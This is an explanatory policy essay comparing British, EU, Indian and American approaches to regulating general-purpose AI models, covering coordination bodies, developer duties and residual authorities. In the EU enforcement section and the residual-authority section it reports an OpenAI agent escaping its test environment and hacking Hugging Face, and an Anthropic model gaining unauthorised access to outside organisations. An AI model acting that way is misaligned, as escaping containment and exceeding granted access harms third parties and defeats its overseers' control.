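Ball recalls that the Government Digital Service, which put many public services online, did well in its early years because the Cabinet Office could pressure reluctant departments. A central AI team might have the same advantage. But no statute protects the central functions, so they last only as long as ministers want them.

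### India's coordinating group

In November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which recommend a standing AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A committee of technology and policy experts would advise the group, and an AI Safety Institute would handle technical work such as testing. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would continue to enforce the law in their own fields. The guidelines also recommend a national database of AI incidents, which could help officials notice when failures in different sectors have the same cause.

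These are recommendations, so they give the group no power to order a regulator to act or a developer to change its model. The drafting committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India didn't need a separate AI law for now, but it found weaknesses in those laws. India's main technology statute dates from 2000, and its categories, such as "intermediary", don't make clear what AI developers and deployers must do. Changing the statute would require Parliament to act.

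### Finding a gap and closing it

Critics of coordination object that a body without powers cannot close the gaps it finds. In the loan example, the central team could warn every regulator concerned, and banks and letting agents might then stop using the model, but the team could not make the developer fix the fault. American agencies have faced a similar difficulty coordinating their work on chemicals.

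Supporters reply that a central body's findings can lead to legislation. The white paper's best example is self-driving cars. British law kept roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, which doesn't work when software drives. No regulator could solve that problem alone, so a specialist government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, worked on policies to fill the gap. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

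That case had advantages that general-purpose models lack. One department was clearly responsible for roads, and manufacturers wanted rules because they needed them to sell their cars. A law on general-purpose models would involve many departments, and some developers would oppose it.

Legislation can also be slow after the government has accepted that it is needed. Britain set up a Digital Markets Unit for the largest technology companies in 2021, but Parliament did not give it the necessary legal powers until 2024. DSIT described the gap for general-purpose models in February 2024, and ministers tabled their clause on inspecting and testing models in October 2026. Developers released several generations of models in the meantime.

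## The case for duties on the companies that build the models

In the loan example, neither the FCA nor a central team could make the developer correct a model that overestimates irregular earnings. Supporters of upstream duties would make developers legally responsible for finding and reducing such faults, starting before any bank buys the model. The chemicals law REACH is a precedent, since it makes manufacturers assess their own substances. The EU has applied a similar idea to general-purpose models, and three American states have passed narrower laws.

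The argument begins with the fact that one flaw in a model can affect many organisations. If a developer supplies a model to 20 product makers, each with 50 customers, a flaw in it can affect 1,000 organisations, overseen by perhaps a dozen regulators. An organisation that notices the flaw can work around it, but the next customer will have to discover it again. If the developer fixes the model, everyone who moves to the new version gets the fix.

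The developer is usually the only company that can fix an error in the model itself, because the firms it supplies can't search the training data for the cause or retrain the model from the beginning. The developer can also test for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company has access. This testing matters most for uses such as planning a biological attack, which no regulated deployer will check for.

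An upstream duty can replace repeated work. All 1,000 organisations need the same basic facts about what the model can do and where it tends to fail, and the developer could write them down once. Some supporters also expect a single upstream duty to replace many partial duties downstream, but that goes too far. A developer doesn't know the bank's borrowers or a hospital's patients, and people disagree about how well it can assess uses it doesn't control.

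### What the EU requires of every developer

The EU's 2024 AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. The chapter applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

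The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rough test for which models count as general-purpose. Training must have taken more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, and the model must be able to generate language, images or video. A firm that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

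Every developer has had four duties since August 2025:

- **A technical file.** It describes the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The developer must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- **Information for downstream firms.** Product makers must get enough to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties.
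- **A copyright policy.** The developer must explain how it complies with EU copyright law, including how it respects owners who opt out of having their work used for training.
- **A training summary.** The developer must publish an overview of the content it used to train the model.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical file or the information for downstream firms, unless the model is among the most powerful. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Compliance Hub.

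A developer can meet all four duties with a model that makes serious mistakes, as long as it describes the model accurately. The duties help a bank or hospital only if a product maker reads the information and acts on it.

### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the number like this:

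training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is just over the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users.

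The developer of a model designated or presumed to pose systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model from hackers and thieves.

The Act's broad definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the supply chain. That could include the British government's example of a hidden bias that affects both healthcare and recruitment. But the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Developers should also look for other systemic risks, but the code gives much less detail on those.

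The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories to the safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model, with their test results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

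### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year, the AI Office could discuss these duties with developers but not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But informal talks remain the office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

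The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By the start of September, more than 30 companies had received them. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

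Two incidents that summer made the safety requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

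Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption would be awkward in a law that regulates developers, since a model that breaks out of a test can do harm before anyone sells it. However, the Act still covers tests under real-world conditions.

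By November the Commission was asking both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories wanted the Commission to go beyond questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

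The AI Office took about three weeks to use its power to demand information. Britain has been much slower to use its power to designate AI suppliers in finance. It is not yet known whether the AI Office will use its stronger powers against a developer that resists.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement against model developers but delayed the rules on high-risk uses. The rules for systems such as recruitment tools now begin on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. For at least 16 months, the EU can therefore enforce the Act's duties on model developers but not most of its duties on the firms that build or use high-risk systems. Those firms must still follow existing sector law.

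The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility under the AI Act for supervising products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on a model it trained itself. The same applies to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this power covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

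CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions where sector authorities are already established, including regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used by financial institutions, police, border agencies and courts. A bank that trained its own model and built a loan tool on it would probably still deal with its financial regulator about the tool. The EU has thus expanded the role of its horizontal regulator while preserving the authority of several sector regulators.

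One new rule resembles a measure that Wang and colleagues suggested as a last resort. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such images can come from a social network, a phone app or a private computer, so they are hard to assign to any one sector.

### From a developer to a hospital

Suppose a European software firm uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that reads patients' records and flags anyone who needs a follow-up scan. The model often overlooks details in the middle of long documents, so the tool misses a recommendation on page nine of one patient's file. A hospital could catch such errors if the model's developer told the software firm about this weakness and the firm told the hospital.

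| From and to | What should pass | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to software firm | The model's intended tasks, permitted uses, abilities and limits, maximum input, and kinds of training data | AI Office |
| Software firm to hospital | The tool's medical purpose, performance and known risks, with instructions for staff | The body that certifies the device, and the national device regulator |
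| Hospital to software firm | Failures and serious incidents | National device and health authorities |
| Software firm to developer | Evidence that the fault comes from the model | Mostly the contract between them |

In the first step, the Act requires a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Its detailed list includes the maximum input length but doesn't specifically mention test results on long documents. Developers of the most powerful models must record their evaluation results in the file for the AI Office, but product makers have no right to see it. The software firm could argue that it can't understand the model's limits without the results, but it might have to complain to the AI Office to get them.

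The second step depends mainly on medical device law. Before selling the tool, the firm has to show, usually to an independent certification body, that the tool works for its stated purpose. It therefore has to test complete patient records, including long ones, whatever the developer told it. The AI Act will add requirements on matters such as human oversight. The Commission had proposed that these requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that under the final deal they still will, with their application delayed to August 2028.

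The hospital has to follow the firm's instructions and train its staff. If a doctor discovers the missed scan, the hospital can tell the firm, which must report serious incidents to the national device regulator. That regulator can make the firm warn other hospitals or take the tool off the market, but it can't order the developer to retrain the model.

The hardest part is getting information back to the developer. The software firm has a commercial reason to report the fault, but the developer may give a small customer little attention. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies will need a written agreement setting out the information and technical help the developer must provide. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream firms. If a legal technology company reported the same weakness, the office could connect the two reports, which neither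 a medical nor a legal regulator could easily do.

The EU's upstream duties therefore help the medical regulator without replacing it. They would help less if a doctor pasted the record into an ordinary chatbot, because no medical software firm would have tested the chatbot for that purpose, and the hospital's own rules might be the only check.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

American states have chosen a narrower set of duties for "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules can't keep up with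 the technology.

The laws apply to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The main differences are in timing and enforcement:

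| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
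| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with extra duties for large developers |

All three laws treat a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve one of the following: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human supervision; or the model's escape from control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical".

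The hospital's missed scans would not qualify even if they harmed 60 patients, because they are separate errors and not of a listed kind. Bad loans and biased recruitment would not qualify either. The states leave all of these to existing regulators and, unlike the EU, don't require developers to give product makers the information those makers need to comply with sector law. New York has, unusually, assigned a horizontal law to a financial regulator.

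Supporters see the laws partly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to harm. California's answer is to let developers design their own precautions, require them to publish what they do, and give officials ways to check. But the report also calls for stronger independent evaluation, without which the state would mostly have to trust the developers.

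Illinois has gone furthest in checking AI developers, by requiring annual audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Financial auditors have common standards and years of training in applying them, while people still argue about how to test an AI model. The delay until 2028 gives auditors some time to prepare.

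### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. President Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, internal and outside audits, and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

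The accord has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Its reported terms concern how each company manages itself and do not change the position of sector regulators. They do not give a bank or medical regulator the right to see an audit, or a hospital the right to be told about a fault.

The administration has been less hands-off than this suggests. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government checks of advanced models for national security risks, for up to a month before release, according to Newsday. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was complaining that the government regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria". The government had also placed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them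 after the company added safeguards. These are also controls on developers, but developers can't easily prepare for criteria they haven't seen.

### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to put federal duties into law. The most detailed early proposal was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would use the states' $500 million revenue threshold and impose similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. A new centre in the Department of Commerce would license the organisations that audit developers. In return, the bill would bar states from regulating model development for three years.

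The draft leaves most deployers to existing law, but it would still have some effect on them. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports a law firm's prediction that the developers' obligations would spread through contracts with suppliers and customers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

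A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also override state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes its transparency rules but warns that the restriction on states does not depend on them. If a court struck down the federal duties, states might still be unable to impose their own. In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would exceed Illinois's $1 million limit on the fifth day.

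None of these had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects more willingness to regulate but points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

### Thresholds, large firms and developers out of reach

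Thresholds based on computing power go out of date, as Wang and colleagues objected. They can also catch ordinary models and miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If a developer found a way to train models with a fifth of the computing power, a model that used to need 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and would fall below the EU's threshold with the same abilities.

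The EU has partly prepared for this, because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify it. The states have less flexibility. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them.

Another objection is that compliance favours large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and safety teams over more revenue. Sean Reed (2026) reports this complaint about the Illinois law in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Critics may take this as a sign that the bill suits the two companies, but it may also mean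 that they prefer one set of rules to fifty. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI urges Congress to build on the three state laws.

This objection is weaker in the United States, where a start-up avoids the heaviest duties until its annual revenue reaches $500 million. If anything, the penalties for companies above that threshold are light, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company exactly at it. The objection is stronger in the EU, where the four basic duties apply to developers of every size, although open-source developers are exempt from two of them.

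Foreign developers and open-weight models are harder to regulate. EU law applies to an American or Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, and usually requires it to appoint a representative there. This works well if the company has European customers it doesn't want to lose. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download may have no offices or revenue in the EU, so a fine would be difficult to collect.

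Even a cooperative developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The Commission could order the developer to stop offering the weights, but a hospital that had already downloaded them could run the model on its own computers indefinitely. The developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't make the hospital install it. A health regulator could tell the hospital to stop using the old version if it knew the hospital had it.

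## The case for a residual authority

Laws on AI developers usually list the harms they cover. California, New York and Illinois specify which kinds of catastrophe count, and the EU's code of practice concentrates on four dangers. Supporters of a residual authority argue that no such list can be complete, because nobody can predict every way a general-purpose model will cause harm. They conclude that someone should have legal power over the harms left out, much as the Toxic Substances Control Act gave the EPA power over chemicals that other statutes missed.

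For example, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in the summer of 2026, lawyers argued about whether the EU's AI Act, which exempts most testing, covered the incident. A residual authority could instead have started by asking whether the developer had put other people at risk and whether a more specific law already dealt with that risk.

A residual authority also allows faster action, because a regulator that already has the power can act as soon as it understands the problem. Britain's Digital Markets Unit had to wait three years for its powers.

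*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, compares AI with medicines, finance and climate policy. It finds that British regulation in these fields developed gradually as harm grew. It concludes that governments can confidently set up and empower AI regulators early, then adjust the regulators' functions as evidence comes in. The history supports adjusting regulators over time better than it supports setting them up early, since these regimes mostly grew after the harm.

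Legislatures have created this kind of authority in at least three ways: a general duty of care, a safety-net statute, and a broad power to take firms to court.

### General duties of care

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". OSHA has detailed standards for ladders, noise and many other things, and it uses this general duty clause where no standard fits.

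In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer, Dawn Brancheau. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it penalised SeaWorld under the general duty clause. Congress enacted that clause in 1970, and it allowed OSHA to act on a hazard Congress hadn't considered. A federal appeals court upheld OSHA's decision in 2014, with one judge dissenting.

Britain had a similar problem with workplace safety law before 1974. Parliament had passed separate laws for factories, mines, offices and farms. A committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that the rules were too numerous and detailed, and that they still left millions of workers unprotected. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 added general duties that apply to almost all work.

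Section 6 extends those duties to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that it is "safe and without risks to health". They must also arrange any necessary testing and pass on safety information. An inspector who thinks an activity involves a risk of serious injury can issue a notice that stops it before anyone gets hurt.

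This is close to what many people want for AI, but the existing wording fits models badly. The maker of a warehouse robot clearly supplies an article for use at work, but a developer that offers a language model over the internet may not. A model that overestimates irregular earnings can ruin a borrower without posing a risk to anyone's health in the ordinary sense. A general duty for AI would have to specify what it covers and which harms count, even if it didn't specify their causes.

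### A safety-net statute

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products and has applied since December 2024. Its main rule requires economic operators to "place or make available on the market only safe products." The regulation is residual because it applies "in so far as there are no specific provisions with the same objective" in EU law. If a specific law covers some of a product's risks, the regulation still applies to the rest.

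Suppose a talking companion device for adults encourages a lonely user to stop taking medicine. There may be no specific EU safety law covering that risk, but national authorities could still find the device unsafe under the General Product Safety Regulation and order a recall. When judging a product's safety, they can consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", and the regulation's preamble cites a definition of health that includes mental well-being. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a "safety net" for AI in products that don't count as high-risk.

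The safety-net law leaves large gaps for general-purpose models. It protects only consumers, so a hospital's record-reading tool falls outside it. It also defines a product as an "item", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software with no device attached. If it doesn't, the companion device is covered, but its chatbot may not be when offered on a website.

### Broad enforcement powers

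The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers" that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

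Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require firms to register or submit test results. The FTC enforces it by investigating and bringing cases, usually after something has gone wrong. But the section applies to most industries, and to developers as well as deployers.

In 2023 the FTC used section 5 of the FTC Act against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using such systems for security. In 2024 the FTC acted against a supplier, Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed but invented customer reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership but with the wording of section 5 unchanged, cancelled that order, saying that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

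Every state has its own law against deceptive or unfair business practices, and its attorney general can usually enforce it. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. The state did not need to involve a medical regulator to pursue its allegation that the company had exaggerated the tool's accuracy. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about how the tool worked and where it could fail.

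The largest test so far began on 14 October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), their central allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. The complaints allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on rules for all companies.

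These harms would be hard to assign to a sector regulator. A medical regulator might take an interest in the advice on medicines, but no regulator licenses conversation. Under consumer law, a state can bring all the complaints in one case against the company that built both the model and the product.

A deception case starts from what a company said about its product, so, awkwardly, a developer that promises nothing is harder to sue than one that describes its safety work in public. If a developer has made no promises, the state would have to prove unfairness, which means showing that the developer's conduct caused an injury users couldn't avoid.

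If the bank in the loan example were American, the FTC, unlike a bank regulator, could investigate the developer but couldn't sue the bank, because Section 5 excludes banks. The FTC would still have to show why the developer, and not the bank that relied on the estimates, was responsible for the borrowers' losses.

### Britain's unfinished legislation

Britain has no comparable law written for AI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI (Regulation) Bill in 2023 as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual member rather than the government. A later version lapsed earlier in 2026 when the parliamentary session ended. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) said the bill would create an AI Authority to "coordinate regulators, identify gaps, and monitor systemic AI risks". He cited a survey in which 89 percent of the public supported an independent regulator.

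The authority proposed in Holmes's bill would have had a firmer legal basis than the central functions that DSIT ran, but the tasks he listed went no further than identifying gaps in regulation. It would therefore have been closer to a statutory coordinating body than to a residual authority.

Holmes again called for a cross-sector bill in a House of Lords debate on 4 June. Another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence before any bill, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm.

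Labour's 2024 manifesto made a narrower promise of "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech made a similar commitment. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that no such law had followed by October 2026. Parliament had instead used the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to give ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but ministers hadn't used it. Such a power can fill some gaps without another Act, but it gives companies nothing to comply with until ministers write the regulations.

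The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan argued Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because its copyright law makes training an advanced language model there illegal. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that this was an overstatement. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and copyright owners generally have to sue to enforce their rights.

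Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law, because a developer could license all of its training data and still produce a dangerous model. A developer may also avoid the British rule on training by training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its British case against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

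### *Guardrails for growth*

The fullest British proposal came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). On 18 November they published *Guardrails for growth*, the first report in a series.

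The MPs present regulation as a condition of economic growth. Using OECD estimates, they calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argue that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Their estimate doesn't measure how much of that gain depends on regulation.

The committee's more specific complaint is that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer currently decides what happens. The committee wants elected governments, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

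It found ten gaps in the British framework. Other jurisdictions have at least partial answers to all of them:

| What Britain lacks, according to the committee | A partial counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and of acceptable risk | Three American states define catastrophic risk |
| A legal right of access to models | The EU's AI Office can test models itself |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
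| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | California makes large developers report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Evidence of safety before release | The three states require a report on each new model |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | The EU and the three states require it |
| A power to restrict or halt deployment | The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
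| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights | The EU applies its systemic-risk duties to the most powerful open models |
| Adequate liability and redress | A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software |
| Adequate protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois have specific protections |

Most of these are gaps in upstream law, and Parliament could fill them one at a time. It could require incident reports within 72 hours, for example, without giving anyone a catch-all power.

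The committee's proposed statutory duty on developers to prevent harm goes further, because it would apply to dangers that the ten items don't mention. No developer can prevent all harm from a product that millions of people use for their own purposes, so the duty would probably need a limit like "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act. It would also need a definition of harm, which is the first gap on the committee's list. If the definition covered only death and mass disruption, it would leave out the bad loans, but adding financial loss would bring in many other cases too.

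The committee also proposed a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to halt a deployment. A developer may speak more openly to the institute's testers if they can't block its product, but the regulator would then depend on those testers to pass on what they learned.

Alongside a duty, the MPs recommend targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They don't claim that a duty would be enough, partly because the committee accepts that the American and Chinese companies behind most of the leading models are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop a company from offering a model in Britain, but not from training it in California.

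### The government's first response

By convention, a government has two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave an early indication of that reply on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned him at a parliamentary hearing. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

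Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. It warned, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people at the leading developers had told him intervention was needed.

He then set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Verification might involve experts working inside the companies. Byrne replied that the principles echoed much of his committee's report but pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

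Burnham's principles of transparency and verification match items on the committee's list. His principle of control might lead to a power to halt deployment, since he said people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong. But he offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and none was a commitment to a duty of care or a new regulator. Within days, the business secretary went on the BBC to defend relying on existing regulators.

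### Whether firms would know what to do

Critics often object that general duties don't specify what firms must do. An engineer can check a ladder against a standard, but a developer has no equivalent test for "prevent harm". Cautious firms may then spend too much on precautions, while others risk relying on a lenient interpretation.

The court rejected SeaWorld's argument that it lacked fair warning, because the company's own safety procedures and incident records showed it knew about the danger. Large AI developers publish frameworks and test results that describe what their models might do, so they would similarly struggle to claim that those risks came as a surprise.

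The American clause is fair to employers because it covers only "recognized" hazards, which can include dangers that no rule lists. But this means it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has noticed. Under a similar duty, a developer whose model failed in a completely new way might not have broken the law the first time. The authority would still be useful if the failure happened again, which could be within hours for a model that a thousand organisations use.

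Britain deals with vagueness by adding detail later, through codes of practice that the safety regulator can approve under the 1974 Act. In a prosecution, a firm that had not followed a relevant code has to show that it complied with the law in some other way. An AI regulator could also approve codes, and revise them as models changed. This would restore a good deal of certainty, although small developers might treat each code as a list of compulsory rules.

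### Duplication and its opposite

An AI authority with power over every sector may also duplicate the work of sector regulators. The medical device regulator and the AI authority could both investigate the same hospital software firm and disagree about what counts as safe.

Legislators usually prevent overlap between general and specific laws by making the general law give way. The EU's product safety regulation applies only where more specific EU law doesn't, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Act gives way where another federal agency exercises its own authority over working conditions. Such clauses reduce duplication but create disputes about where one law ends and another begins. In 2016 a panel of federal judges ruled that AT&T's status as a phone company put it beyond the FTC's reach, even for services that weren't regulated as telephone services. The full appeals court reversed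 that decision in 2018. Had the panel's ruling stood, an exemption meant to prevent duplicate regulation would have left some conduct regulated by neither the FTC nor the Federal Communications Commission.

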